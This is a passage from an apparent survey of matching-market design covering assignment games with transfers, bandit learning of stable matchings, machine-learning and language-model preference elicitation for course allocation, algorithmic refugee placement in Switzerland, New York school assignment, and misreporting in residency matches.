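*The Assignment Game I* (Shapley and Shubik, 1971) models a market in which everyone measures the value of a match in money. An outcome consists of a matching and a payment, or transfer, within each matched pair. It is stable if nobody would rather be alone and no two people could both do better by matching with each other and agreeing on a payment. Two people could both do better whenever the value they could create together exceeds the total they currently receive.

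Suppose employers p1 and p2 each need one worker, and any job costs a worker 2 in time and effort. The table shows what each worker's labour is worth to each employer, minus that cost.

| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| p2 | 11 − 2 = 9 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The most valuable pair is p1–a1, but it leaves p2 with a2, for a total of 14. Matching p1 with a2 and p2 with a1 gives a total of 17. This matching is stable if a1 earns 8 and a2 earns 5, because employer p1 then gains 5 from a2 but would gain only 4 from a1, and p2 gains 3 from a1 but would gain only 1 from a2. Although p1 values a1 more than p2 does, p2 has the worse alternative and will therefore pay a larger premium for a1. If both workers had to earn the same, both employers would want a1.

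A stable outcome always maximises total value. If two people would be paired in some other matching, they must already receive at least as much in the stable outcome as they could create together, or they would leave and match with each other. Anyone the other matching leaves unmatched must also already receive at least what they would get alone. Added together, participants' payoffs in the stable outcome are therefore at least the other matching's total value. Payments only move money within pairs, so these payoffs add up to the total value of the stable matching, which must be at least as high as the other's.

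Stability leaves more freedom over how to divide the value. In the example, a1 must earn between 2 and 5 more than a2, each worker must earn at least 2, and neither employer can pay more than the work is worth. The best stable wages for the employers are 4 for a1 and 2 for a2, and the best for the workers are 11 and 9. Shapley and Shubik prove that every such market has one stable division that is best for everyone on one side and another that is best for everyone on the other. Thompson proposed the midpoint between these two, here 7.5 and 5.5, as a fair division in 1981, according to *Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment market*.

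### Measuring instability

*Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues, 2021) studies a platform that does not know what any match is worth. In each round, the platform chooses a matching and the payments, then receives a noisy but honest report from each matched person on both sides.

No platform can guarantee stability in every round while it is learning. Suppose the platform knows every value in the example except what a2's work is worth to p1, which could be anything from 6 to 10. If it is worth 10, the only stable matching is p1–a2 and p2–a1. If it is worth 6, that matching has a total value of only 13, so the only stable matching is p1–a1 and p2–a2. Either choice could be unstable, so the platform needs to measure how unstable a matching is.

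Lost total value is a poor measure because payments cancel out when everyone's gains are added up. If both workers earn 8, the matching that creates 17 loses no total value, yet p1 now gains only 2. Together, p1 and a1 receive 8 but could create 10 by matching with each other, so they would leave.

Jagadeesan and colleagues instead use Subset Instability, the most that any group could gain by leaving and matching among themselves:

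instability = max over groups S of [V(S) − Σ (u(i) + τ(i))]

Here V(S) is the highest total value that the group's members could create among themselves. The sum runs over the members, where u(i) is what member i gets from their current match and τ(i) is the payment they receive, which is negative if they pay. The table applies the formula to four outcomes.

| Matching | Wages of a1, a2 | Lost total value | Subset Instability | Pair with most to gain |
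|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1–a2, p2–a1 | 8, 5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| p1–a2, p2–a1 | 8, 8 | 0 | 2 | p1 and a1 |
| p1–a1, p2–a2 | 6, 4 | 3 | 3 | p2 and a1 |
| p1–a1, p2–a2 | 8, 2 | 3 | 4 | p1 and a2 |

Subset Instability is zero only when the outcome is stable, and it is at least as large as the total value lost, because one possible group is everybody. It also equals the smallest total subsidy that would persuade everyone to stay. In the second row, giving p1 an extra 2 is enough, because p1 and a1 then receive the full 10 they could create together. A platform can therefore interpret its total regret as the amount it would have to spend to keep its users from leaving for a rival that already knew their preferences but could not run at a loss.

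The subsidy version is also much easier to compute. With 20 people on each side, there are more than a trillion possible groups, but the subsidies only have to satisfy 400 conditions for pairs and 40 for individuals.

### MatchUCB

The algorithm that Jagadeesan and colleagues propose, MatchUCB, applies the upper confidence bound method to both sides of the market:

1. The platform keeps a range of plausible values for what each person would get from each partner. Values lie between −1 and 1, and at first every range covers all of this.
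2. In each round, it treats the top of every range as the true value and computes a stable outcome. The matching is the one with the highest total value, and the same optimisation problem yields the payments.
3. It carries out the matching and payments, and uses the reports to narrow the ranges for the pairs that matched.

Optimism works because the instability of the chosen outcome is at most the combined width of the ranges for the matched pairs, as long as every range contains the true value. Under the optimistic values, no group could gain by leaving. A group's true alternatives are worth no more than the optimistic ones, so overestimating them cannot give the group a new reason to leave. Its current matches may be worth less than estimated, but the group can gain by leaving only as much as the platform overestimated those matches, and the platform is collecting data on them.

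Suppose the platform overestimates the value of a1's work to p1 as 16 instead of 12 and knows everything else. It then matches p1 with a1 and p2 with a2, and might set wages of 9 for a1 and 3 for a2. The platform expects p1 to gain 7, but p1 gains only 3. If p1 and a2 left their partners for each other, they could gain a total of 4, equal to the overestimate. The round also produces a sample of p1's value for a1.

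Low instability does not determine how much each side gains. Employer p1 gains 8 under the stable wages that are best for employers and 1 under those that are best for workers, although both sets of wages have zero instability.

### How regret grows with the market

With N participants in total and at most n present in any round, MatchUCB's regret over T rounds is at most of order N√(nT), ignoring logarithmic factors. When everyone takes part in every round, this bound becomes N^(3/2)√T, and Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. This limit holds even if regret counts only the total value lost to suboptimal matchings, and Subset Instability is always at least as large as that loss.

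The platform can learn faster if preferences have a known structure. If people fall into types, those of the same type have the same preferences and are equally attractive to others, and the platform knows each person's type. If preferences are linear, each person has hidden tastes for d known characteristics of their partners, much like the weights in the contextual models described earlier. The table compares the bounds, without constants and logarithms, for 1,000 participants who all take part in a million rounds.

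| Preferences | Order of regret | Average instability per person per round | If the market were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | N√(nT) | 0.032 | About three times higher |
| Linear, d = 5 | d√N√(nT) | 0.005 | The same |
| C = 10 types | C√(nT) | 0.0003 | About three times lower |

Types help most because every match provides information about everyone of the same two types. That bound depends on the total number of people who ever use the platform only through a logarithm, so each person could match just once, provided that the types capture what people want.

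The constants matter in practice. With 1,000 participants and a million rounds, MatchUCB's margin for uncertainty is so wide that a pair must match about 1,300 times before the range for a value near zero starts to narrow. Trying every pair that often would take more than 660,000 rounds if there are 500 people on each side.

The platform can also keep regret logarithmic if one matching is clearly better than the rest, but it has to choose payments more carefully. Suppose a service is worth 2 to a customer and costs the provider 1. If the platform overestimates the customer's value even slightly and charges the full estimate, the customer would rather leave. A modified MatchUCB avoids such payments once its estimates are accurate enough. Its regret is at most of order N⁵ log(NT)/Δ², where N is the number of participants and Δ is the gap in total value between the best and second-best matchings.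 With 20 participants, the factor N⁵ is 3.2 million.

A platform can eventually recover what it spends on learning if finding another partner elsewhere costs each person some amount ε. The platform can then charge each person up to about ε without driving anyone away. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that it takes on the order of N/ε² rounds to start making a profit, again ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 participants and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 rounds.

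### The same measure without payments

When participants cannot pay each other, Jagadeesan and colleagues still measure instability by the subsidy needed to keep everyone in. Two people will not leave their matches for each other if either prefers their current match, so the subsidy only has to satisfy one of them. Regret by this measure is at most of order N^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithms. The algorithm is equivalent to the UCB platform that Liu, Mania and Jordan analysed, but unlike their bounds, this one does not get worse as the gaps between how much a participant values different partners shrink.

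That is partly because the measure counts less of the harm. In the earlier market with two players and two arms, p1 prefers a1 by only 0.01, p2 prefers a2 by 1, and both arms prefer p1. If p1 wrongly keeps a2 for 10,000 rounds, p2 loses 10,000. But a subsidy of 0.01 per round would stop p1 from leaving, so the total instability is only 100.

Payments would make p2's loss count. If both arms prefer p1 to p2 by the same amount, the wrong matching reduces total value by 1.01 in every round, and its Subset Instability is at least 1.01. p2 could also pay more for a2, and p1 would have almost no reason to pay as much.

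### Changing conditions and strategic partners

Min and colleagues extend the model with payments to markets whose conditions change during the day. On a ride-hailing platform, these conditions might include where the cars are and what rides cost. At each step, the platform matches drivers with riders, sets payments between them, and takes an action that influences what happens next. It aims for each matching to be stable when it is made and for total value to be high over the whole day.

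The algorithm uses optimistic estimates for both goals. The total value of the best matching under these estimates is an upper bound on what a step can yield, so the platform can use it to plan its actions. When values and changes in conditions depend linearly on known features, regret over K days grows as √K, so halving the average daily loss takes four times as many days. However, in this model, only the platform's separate action changes conditions. In a real city, the matching changes them too, because matching a driver with a rider going to the airport also moves the car there.

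The value of a match may also depend on how the partners behave. In *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis, 2025), each matched pair plays a zero-sum game, in which one partner's gain is the other's loss. The players do not know the payoffs at first and cannot pay each other. In one example, player p can guarantee an average payoff of at most 0 against partner a1 but 1 against partner a2, so p prefers a2.

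Participants keep optimistic estimates of the payoff for every combination of actions. They rank partners by the value of the estimated game, and the platform runs deferred acceptance on these rankings. The regret bound grows with √T and with the square root of the number of action combinations, so giving both partners three actions instead of one triples it. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis motivate the model with students choosing how much effort to put in and universities adjusting the academic environment. Both sides can gain when a student works harder, so a zero-sum game fits this example poorly. The paper leaves games with shared gains to future work.

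### Where payments are possible

Jagadeesan and colleagues use Lyft, TaskRabbit and Airbnb as their main examples, and customers on these platforms already pay the people who serve them. But the platforms only loosely resemble MatchUCB, which sets a separate payment for every pair in every round, based on estimates of what the match is worth to both. Other markets do not allow such payments. Public schools do not sell places, colleges do not normally auction theirs, and almost every country bans the sale of organs.

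Residency lies in between, because hospitals pay residents but the match treats the salary as a fixed feature of the job. *Medical Mis-Match* (House Judiciary Committee majority staff, 2026) argues that this keeps pay low. It reports an average salary of $66,712 and finds that more than 95% of hospitals pay all their residents the same starting salary. Congress exempted the match from antitrust law in 2004. A bill announced in *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) would repeal the exemption.

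NRMP (2025) rejects the argument in a letter to medical educators. It points out that the match neither sets salaries nor forbids applicants to negotiate, and attributes low pay to federal funding and a surplus of applicants. But an applicant has little bargaining power before the match, when programmes cannot promise a place, and even less afterwards, when the result is binding. So being allowed to negotiate does not show that the match has no effect on pay. The committee's figures do not show how much the match affects pay either, since federal funding or ordinary hospital pay scales could also produce low, uniform salaries.

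The model with payments supports part of each case. Individual bargaining would probably make pay less uniform, because programmes could compete for particular applicants and a less popular programme could offer more. It is less clear whether average pay would rise, because a surplus of applicants can hold pay down even when everyone bargains freely. In the two-by-two market, a2 can earn anything from 2 to 9. If a third worker identical to a2 joins, one of the three goes without a job and would accept any wage above 2, which pushes a2's wage down to exactly 2 and a1's to between 4 and 7.

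Bargaining would also require applicants to know more about their own preferences. An applicant submitting a rank-order list only has to decide whether they prefer Seattle to Miami, but to negotiate they also have to decide how much salary they would give up to live in the city they prefer, before they have worked in either.

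## Predicting preferences and outcomes with machine learning

At some business schools, the software that allocates courses asks students to put a number on every course they might take, which can mean dozens of hard judgements. A predictive model can help by estimating what each student wants. Other assignment systems use models to estimate where people would do best by some measure, such as employment or exam results. These aims can conflict, since a student might love a course that does nothing for their career.

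### Why students misreport what they want

A student choosing five courses out of 25 has 53,130 possible schedules. With 300 courses, roughly what the Wharton business school offers in a semester, there are almost 20 billion. Wharton's mechanism, Course Match, therefore asks students to value each course from 0 to 100, and to enter an adjustment for any two courses that are worth more or less together than separately. It gives all students nearly equal budgets of artificial money, then looks for prices at which there are roughly enough seats for each student to get their favourite schedule within budget.

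Budish and Kessler tested Course Match in a laboratory before Wharton adopted it. In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) use their data to argue that its weak point is the form on which students report their preferences. On average, students entered values for only half of the 25 courses and adjusted about one of the 300 possible pairs, and more than half of the students adjusted none. When students compared the schedule they had received with others, about 16% of their answers contradicted their reports. In those cases, the schedule they turned down was typically worth 13% more than the one they chose, according to the values they had reported.

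A student may leave the entry for a pair of courses blank because the two do not interact, or because the student never thought about the pair. According to the CORDIS summary of Seuken's project, people will probably know at most a ranking or the values of their top choices. Even so, 42% of students in the experiment preferred their schedule under Course Match, while 32% preferred their schedule under the auction Wharton was using at the time. Budish and Kessler concluded that students' reports were accurate enough to make Course Match worthwhile.

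### Correcting a report with a few comparisons

Soumalias and colleagues keep Course Match but add a stage in which students answer simple questions:

1. Students fill in the usual form.
2. The mechanism trains a separate neural network for each student, which predicts the value of any schedule from that student's report.
3. It calculates provisional prices to see which schedules each student could afford.
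4. It asks the student which of two affordable schedules they prefer, and uses the answers to retrain the network and choose further questions. The student can stop at any time.
5. It runs Course Match with the networks' predictions in place of the original reports.

In one variant, the mechanism converts the predictions back into the values and adjustments used on the form, so a school can run its existing software on the corrected report. Keeping a separate network for each student means no network can learn from other students' data, but it prevents one student's answers from changing the estimate of another's preferences.

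The table shows an example from the paper. A student wants two courses and can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2.

| Source of values | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Pair chosen | True value of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Student's report | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| Model after one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
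| Model after two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

The mechanism first has the student compare the two affordable pairs with the highest predicted values, courses 2 and 4 (122) and courses 1 and 4 (120). The student prefers 1 and 4, so the model raises its value for course 1 and lowers its value for course 2. The student then compares 1 and 4 with 1 and 3. After that answer, the model ranks the affordable pairs correctly and so identifies the best one, although three of its four values are still wrong.

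Well-chosen questions reveal more about a student's preferences than random ones. The mechanism keeps a list of schedules in the student's order of preference. To add the most promising new schedule, it asks the student to compare it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ordering ten schedules this way takes at most 25 answers and settles all 45 pairs, whereas asking about 25 random pairs settles only about 25.

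Soumalias and colleagues tested the mechanism on simulated groups of 100 students choosing from 25 courses, with 25% more seats than the students needed. In the table, 100 is the average value students get if Course Match knows their full preferences.

| Mechanism | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Course Match, no reporting mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Serial dictatorship in random order | 76.5 | 30.3 |
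| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| With 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| With 10 chosen comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| With 20 chosen comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |

The average student loses 19.5 points to reporting mistakes, and answering ten well-chosen questions recovers 8.3 of them. Replacing serial dictatorship with Course Match gains only 2.8 points when students make the same mistakes under both. Even if nobody else answers any questions, a student who answers ten prefers the resulting schedule 79% of the time and the original one 10% of the time.

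These gains depend on the errors that the simulated students make. They leave out half of the courses, starting with those they like least, and misstate the values of the rest by random amounts with a standard deviation of 23 points. They also forget almost half of their adjustments. Soumalias and colleagues chose these numbers to reproduce Budish and Kessler's data, and the mechanism still helps when the errors are much smaller.

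However, the students in the main simulations answer every comparison correctly. Soumalias and colleagues write that the gains remain high even with many wrong answers, but a follow-up paper, *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the benefit falls by half if students get 16% of the comparisons wrong.

The simulated students also know what they want, even if they report it badly. Comparisons work well against forgetting and carelessness, but they cannot help a student who would hate statistics and has not found out yet. That student would give the same wrong answer every time, and the model would learn the wrong preference.

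### Language models that answer for the student

Students can answer ten comparisons with little effort, but answering hundreds would be tedious. The 2025 paper proposes that each student write one paragraph, which a language model would use to answer the comparisons for them. In its example, a student wants classes close together to have an extra day off, prefers laboratory sessions in the morning, and does not want two courses that cover similar topics. Only the last of these preferences fits naturally into a form about pairs of courses.

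For each comparison, the language model lists the courses in both schedules, notes which of the student's wishes each course meets, checks for courses that complement or duplicate each other, and then chooses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose correctly 72% of the time with these steps and 60% without them. In a simulation, about 300 such answers made the student's schedule worth 19% more than with the form alone, while 20 comparisons answered by the student made it worth 14% more.

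Answers that are wrong more than a quarter of the time can still help because the training method allows for errors. Soumalias and colleagues prove that any accuracy above 50% is enough in principle. To test this in practice, they replaced the language model with a program that made random mistakes. The value of the schedule rose by 27% at 70% accuracy, rose by only 4% at 60%, and fell by 14% at 55%. A student whose paragraph is hard to interpret could therefore end up worse off than if they had only filled in the form.

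The random program at 70% accuracy also did better than the real language model at 72%. This may be because the language model repeats the same mistakes, which do not cancel out as random ones do. The evidence for this is weak, since the language model's true gain could be anywhere from about 13% to 26%. One known recurring weakness is that the model is less reliable when a choice depends on numerical trade-offs.

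Little else is known about bias. Average accuracy does not show whether errors fall mainly on certain students, such as those writing in a second language. The experiment could not have shown this because its students were simulated too. A language model wrote their paragraphs from a list of their values, including which courses went well together. Real students leave things out, and a model that fills the gaps with what students usually want would steer those with unusual tastes towards popular courses. The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats, so students never had to compete for places.

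Inaccuracy is easier to fix than missing information. In a pilot, OpenAI's o1 model answered more than 80% of comparisons correctly before the researchers stopped because of the expense, and models have since improved a great deal. But no model can recover a preference that the student did not mention and the form does not contain.

One safeguard is to show people what the model has concluded. In an experiment with online participants, *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a model that infers what people value from their choices between pairs of options. In one version, the model puts its three strongest inferences into words, and the participant confirms or removes each one. Soumalias and colleagues had considered a similar approach for course allocation, with the model suggesting corrections to the student's form. They rejected it because students might have had to review suggestions for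 tens of courses, all contradicting what they had entered, which is much harder than checking three sentences.

### Placing refugees by predicted employment

Course allocation tries to give students what they want, whereas algorithms for placing refugees have mostly aimed at getting them into work. Bansak, Ferwerda, Hainmueller and others introduced this approach in 2018. Until recently, all the published estimates of its benefits came from rerunning old placements on a computer. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, report the first randomised trial, which they ran with the Swiss migration authority. Their tool works as follows:

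1. For each of Switzerland's 26 cantons, a model trained on earlier arrivals predicts what share of the next three years each adult would spend employed. It uses age, gender, marital status, nationality, native language, date of arrival and the size of the case, meaning the family or individual to be placed.
2. The tool averages the predictions for the adults in a case.
3. It recommends a canton with the aim of maximising employment across all cases, subject to quotas. Because cases arrive one at a time, it simulates future arrivals and tries to keep places free for those who will need them most.
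4. A placement officer accepts the recommendation or overrides it.

Between January 2020 and June 2023, the tool made such recommendations for a random half of eligible cases. For the other half, it drew a canton at random from those with room, which approximates normal Swiss practice. Officers followed 97% of the recommendations, without knowing which kind they were seeing. The two halves had separate but identical quotas, so the algorithm could change who went to each canton but could not improve results by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

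Across the 2,000 cases in the main analysis, adults in the control group worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.3). The effect grew with time. After three years, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of control cases, and the algorithm raised that share by 5.2 points.

The overall effect on months worked is only just distinguishable from zero, and it differs greatly between years. Bansak and colleagues found no clear effect for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but a gain of 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. They attribute the difference to the pandemic, which they say made the relationships in the older data a poor guide. In the early years, refugees placed in a canton from the upper half of their predicted ranking were about as likely to find work as those placed in the lower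 half. The explanation is plausible, and the trial plan mentioned this risk, but the comparison between years was not specified in advance. Retraining the models every quarter could not solve the problem quickly, because the outcome they predict takes three years to observe.

Some of the researchers had invented the method they were testing, but random assignment, blinding and official employment records make it unlikely that this influenced the results.

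The average gain is about three weeks of extra work per adult over three years. Bansak and colleagues estimate that this is worth about 1,300 Swiss francs per adult to the government, after subtracting running costs of 50 francs but not the cost of developing the tool. The tool might do better elsewhere, since the Swiss register lacks data on education, occupation, work experience and knowledge of the local language.

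### Combining predictions with stated preferences

The Swiss authority does not ask refugees where they want to live, and makes exceptions only for reasons such as close family ties or health needs. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller designed a mechanism that uses both refugees' preferences and predicted outcomes. A planner sets a minimum for the average predicted outcome, and families then choose in a fixed order. Each gets its favourite location among those that still allow the final assignment to reach the minimum.

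Suppose three families must be placed in locations A, B and C, one in each. The table gives invented predictions of the percentage of months each family would spend in work.

| Family | A | B | C | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | C, A, B |
| 2 | 35 | 20 | 15 | B, A, C |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 25 | A, B, C |

Without a minimum, every family gets its first choice, but average employment is only 23.3%. The highest possible average is 30%, with family 1 in B, family 2 in A and family 3 in C. Family 1 has the best prospects in A, but family 2 goes there because it would lose 15 points by moving to B, while family 1 loses only 10. The next table shows the effect of raising the minimum.

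| Minimum average | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Average reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C (1st choice) | B (1st) | A (1st) | 23.3 |
| 25 | C (1st) | A (2nd) | B (2nd) | 25.0 |
| 28 | A (2nd) | B (1st) | C (3rd) | 28.3 |
| 30 | B (3rd) | A (2nd) | C (3rd) | 30.0 |

If the minimum average is 25, family 1 can have C, because the average can still reach 25 if family 2 goes to A. Family 2 then cannot have B, because that would lower the average to 23.3.

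The mechanism is a serial dictatorship with a restricted menu, and it is strategy-proof for the same reason as an ordinary serial dictatorship. A family's menu depends on the predictions and on earlier families' choices, not on its own list, so the family cannot gain by misreporting as long as families cannot influence the predictions. The result is efficient among assignments that reach the minimum. The first family gets the best location that any such assignment could give it, the second gets the best that remains possible, and so on, so nobody can do better without someone earlier in the order doing worse.

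The minimum protects only the average across families. When it is 25, for example, family 1 goes to the location where its prospects are worst. The mechanism as described also requires all the families to be known in advance, whereas the Swiss tool has to place each case as it arrives. Another limitation is that the mechanism relies on refugees being able to rank places they may never have seen. Soumalias and colleagues suggest that comparison questions like those for course allocation could help refugees report what matters to them, such as jobs or being near relatives.

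### Optimised assignment in New York's high schools

Better matching can only raise average results if people differ in where they do best. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters (2026), in *Who Gets What in Education*, estimate how much students in New York differ in this way. They divide the result a student would achieve at a school into three parts:

result = student's ability + school's average effect + match effect

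The match effect is how much better or worse the student does at that school than the other two parts would predict. If each school keeps the same number of seats, moving students around does not change the total of the first two parts, because any gain from moving one student to a better school is offset by losses to others. Reassigning students can therefore raise the average only through match effects.

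To estimate schools' average effects and match effects, Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues compare students who have similar backgrounds, earlier scores and rank-order lists but attend different schools, partly because of priorities and lotteries. They assume that the lists capture anything else that affects both where students go and how well they do. They find that average effects have about ten times the variance of match effects, so most students would do best at much the same schools.

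They then simulate four policies for 61,879 students, measuring success by a state maths exam, high school graduation and college attendance. Gains in maths are in standard deviations of student scores, and gains in graduation and attendance are in percentage points.

| Policy | Maths | Graduation | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families rank schools by effectiveness | 0.04 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Schools rank students by how much they would benefit | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
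| Both | 0.07 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| A planner maximises total results | 0.09 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If families ranked schools by effectiveness, the average effect of their first choice on maths scores would rise from 0.08 to 0.64 standard deviations. But they would mostly want the same schools, which have no extra seats, so the gain for the city as a whole would be only 0.04 standard deviations. The first three policies still use deferred acceptance to assign students, while the planner solves Shapley and Shubik's assignment problem with exam results in place of money, which gives the highest total possible under the estimates. Even this would move a student in the middle of the distribution only from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

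These gains would come with drawbacks for students. Under the planner's assignment, they would travel an average of 9.4 miles to school, compared with about 3.1 now. The share attending schools where at least 90% of students are Black or Hispanic would rise from 46% to 75%. If families ranked schools by effectiveness, a typical student would attend what is now their 352nd choice out of 849 programmes.

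According to the simulations, the city could match the planner's gain in maths by closing the least effective 13% of its schools and adding the same number of seats at the most effective ones. Between 2008 and 2017, New York closed 42 of the 294 schools in the study, or 14%. This comparison favours closures because it assumes that the best schools can expand without getting worse. If the seats were instead spread across all remaining schools, the city would have to close 11% of its schools, rather than 7%, to match the 0.04 gain from families ranking by effectiveness.

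The estimates of match effects may also be too low. They cover differences by earlier maths scores, race, gender and how much a student likes a school beyond what those characteristics predict, but a student may suit a school for many other reasons. On the other hand, the simulations assume that a school's effect stays the same whoever attends it, which is hard to believe when the planner's assignment would change the intake of most schools.

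### When predictions and wishes disagree

The case for following stated wishes is that people care about things the model does not predict. A family weighs exam results against the journey, the other pupils and whether a sibling attends the school, and there is no reason to think that results should always come first. A student who would gain a few points in maths from a 9-mile journey may reasonably prefer the school nearby. Experience does not seem to make families put results first, as the New York families in Narita's study who reapplied after learning more tended to ask for schools closer to home.

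The strongest reply is that a list may not express what a family wants. Parents who want the school that will do most for their child, but judge schools by the pupils they attract, have made a factual mistake, and following their list does not give them what they want. In New York, a school's popularity is only weakly related to its effectiveness, and the schools the city closed were about as popular as the rest. Students learn slightly more at schools they like unusually well, but this raises the average maths score by only about 0.016 standard deviations. The parents' list also decides the education of the child, who may later judge the choice differently.

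The evidence so far suggests that much of the gap reflects what families actually want, which makes it a poor justification for overriding their lists. If mistaken beliefs were the main problem, better information should change what families choose. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues cite a field experiment in New York that gave applicants customised information about graduation rates, but the applicants did not shift significantly towards schools with higher rates. A study in Romania found that families would not choose the most effective schools even if they were fully informed. However, some families may have ignored or distrusted the information they received.

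The case for using predicted outcomes is much stronger in Swiss refugee placement. New arrivals may know little about the 26 cantons, and officials would otherwise assign them roughly at random, so the algorithm does not override any choice. Work matters to most refugees and to the taxpayers who support those without it. Bansak and colleagues find that the gains were spread across the range of employment outcomes. They argue that a refugee who did not know their own circumstances would have reason to prefer the employment prospects the algorithm offers.

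The authority could also ask refugees where they want to live, so random placement is not the only alternative to the algorithm. Refugees know their own education, occupation and languages, which the Swiss register leaves out, so their wishes might improve the predictions of employment. The trial also cannot show whether people were happier where the algorithm sent them, because a refugee with a job counts as a success even if they live far from their only friends. Only about 5% of control cases moved to another canton within three years, and the algorithm made no clear difference to this rate, but Swiss law restricts such moves, so the rate is a poor measure of satisfaction.

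People can use an accurate earnings forecast to see how much income a choice is likely to cost them, but not to decide how much that loss should matter to them. Somebody has to decide what the model should predict, and in Switzerland the migration authority chose employment. A model could instead predict whether people will be happy with their match. The Amsterdam model of school switching came closer to this, although most of the pupils it flagged did not switch.

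## Incentives when reports also steer learning

Models that predict preferences learn mostly from what people report, so false reports make their predictions less accurate. On a platform that also uses reports to decide who tries whom, one person's false list can distort everyone's data. No applicant can gain by lying under applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, but some lie anyway.

### Misreporting when honesty is the best strategy

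Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, assigned participants their preferences, so they could tell who misreported them. They recruited 1,714 US medical students shortly after the deadline for submitting real preference lists to the NRMP. Each student entered a simulated market of 50 students and five programmes with ten places each, run by the NRMP's algorithm. Students earned a $50 gift card for matching with the best programme, between $7.50 and $25 for the others, and $5 for going unmatched. Every student had some chance at every programme, so the best strategy was to list all five in order of value.

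Even so, 23% submitted something else. About two-thirds of them listed all five programmes in the wrong order, and most of the others left some out. The misreporters earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for honest students. This gap overstates the harm from misreporting, because the experimenters assigned test scores at random, and students with low scores misreported more often and would have earned less anyway.

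The stakes were tiny compared with a real residency, and only about half of the invited students were in the sample. The task does have some connection with real behaviour, since 33% of students who admitted misreporting to the NRMP also misreported in the task, compared with 23% of the others. But two-thirds of the admitted misreporters reported truthfully in the task.

*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) reports a survey of the 2012 match in which 17% of respondents said their list differed from their true preferences. Only 5% said they had done this strategically, and two people reported a mistake. The rest gave other reasons, often location or family. They may have taken "preferences" to mean their opinion of the training alone, in which case their lists could be honest. The 5% is therefore the better estimate of deliberate gaming in the real match, while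 the 23% suggests how many students might misunderstand the incentives. The two sources also differ on who misreports. Women misreported more often in the experiment, but men more often admitted to strategy in the survey.

Students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were 12 percentage points more likely to be honest in the experiment, though students who look for official advice may differ in other ways. Switching to another stable mechanism would not remove the confusion, because no stable mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, as Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved. Obvious strategy-proofness requires the worst result of honesty to be at least as good as the best result of a lie.

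### Pressure to rank a programme first

A false list can also be a sensible response to pressure from a programme. If a programme ranks an applicant high enough to guarantee a place, the applicant will match there if they rank it first. The programme can therefore ask the applicant to promise to rank it first, and if they match elsewhere, it knows they broke the promise by ranking another programme higher.

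In *A conditional match rate anomaly and ranking pressure in residency matching programs*, Ando and Kitahara (2025) look for this pressure in published match rates. About 50% of US applicants match with the first programme on their list. Among those it rejects, only about 30% match with their second, and the rates for the third and fourth are similar. In their model, every programme is equally likely to accept an applicant, and some of the programmes that would accept also demand to be ranked first. The US rates then imply that about 10% of willing programmes make this demand. In Japan, where the match does not explicitly ban the practice, the figure is 27%. Applicants end up an average of 0.77 places lower on their true ranking in the US and 0.21 places lower in Japan.

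These estimates depend heavily on the model. The model implies that 29% of US applicants face pressure from at least one programme, but only 3% of respondents to Rees-Jones's survey said a programme had offered to rank them higher in return for a high position, though pressure can be subtler than an explicit offer. The same match rates would also arise without pressure if 29% of applicants were certain to get their first choice and everyone else had a 30% chance at each programme. Ando and Kitahara accept that an extreme distribution could reproduce the pattern, but think it unlikely to do so in both countries and in different years.

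They propose that the clearinghouse sometimes swap the first two programmes on a list at random, so that a missing match no longer proves a broken promise. In their model, this would cut the loss to 6% of its current level in the US and 42% in Japan. But the clearinghouse would have to swap 46% of US lists to give applicants who kept their promise even a 15% chance of appearing to have broken it. Applicants could also cancel the swap by putting a programme that is sure to reject them in second place, so the swaps would create a new reason to misreport.

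### Learning from lists that are not honest

Some false lists do not harm the people who submit them but still distort what a model learns. Students often leave out schools that would never admit them, and a model that treats their lists as truthful infers that they dislike those schools. *Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences* (Che, Hahm and He, 2023) cites a study of university applicants in Victoria, Australia, in which 35% passed up a lower-tuition option by mistake. At most a fifth of those mistakes affected the outcome.

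In one example, three schools use the same lottery number for each student, and school a is the hardest to get into, followed by b and then c. A student prefers b to a and a to c. Any number good enough for a is also good enough for b, so the student loses nothing by submitting b, c, a. Anyone who took this list at face value would wrongly conclude that the student prefers c to a.

Che and colleagues' method infers a preference only where a mistake would have been costly:

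1. Simulate the lottery many times. For each draw, record which schools would admit the student and which of them the submitted list would lead to.
2. Infer that the student prefers that school to the others that would admit them in that draw.
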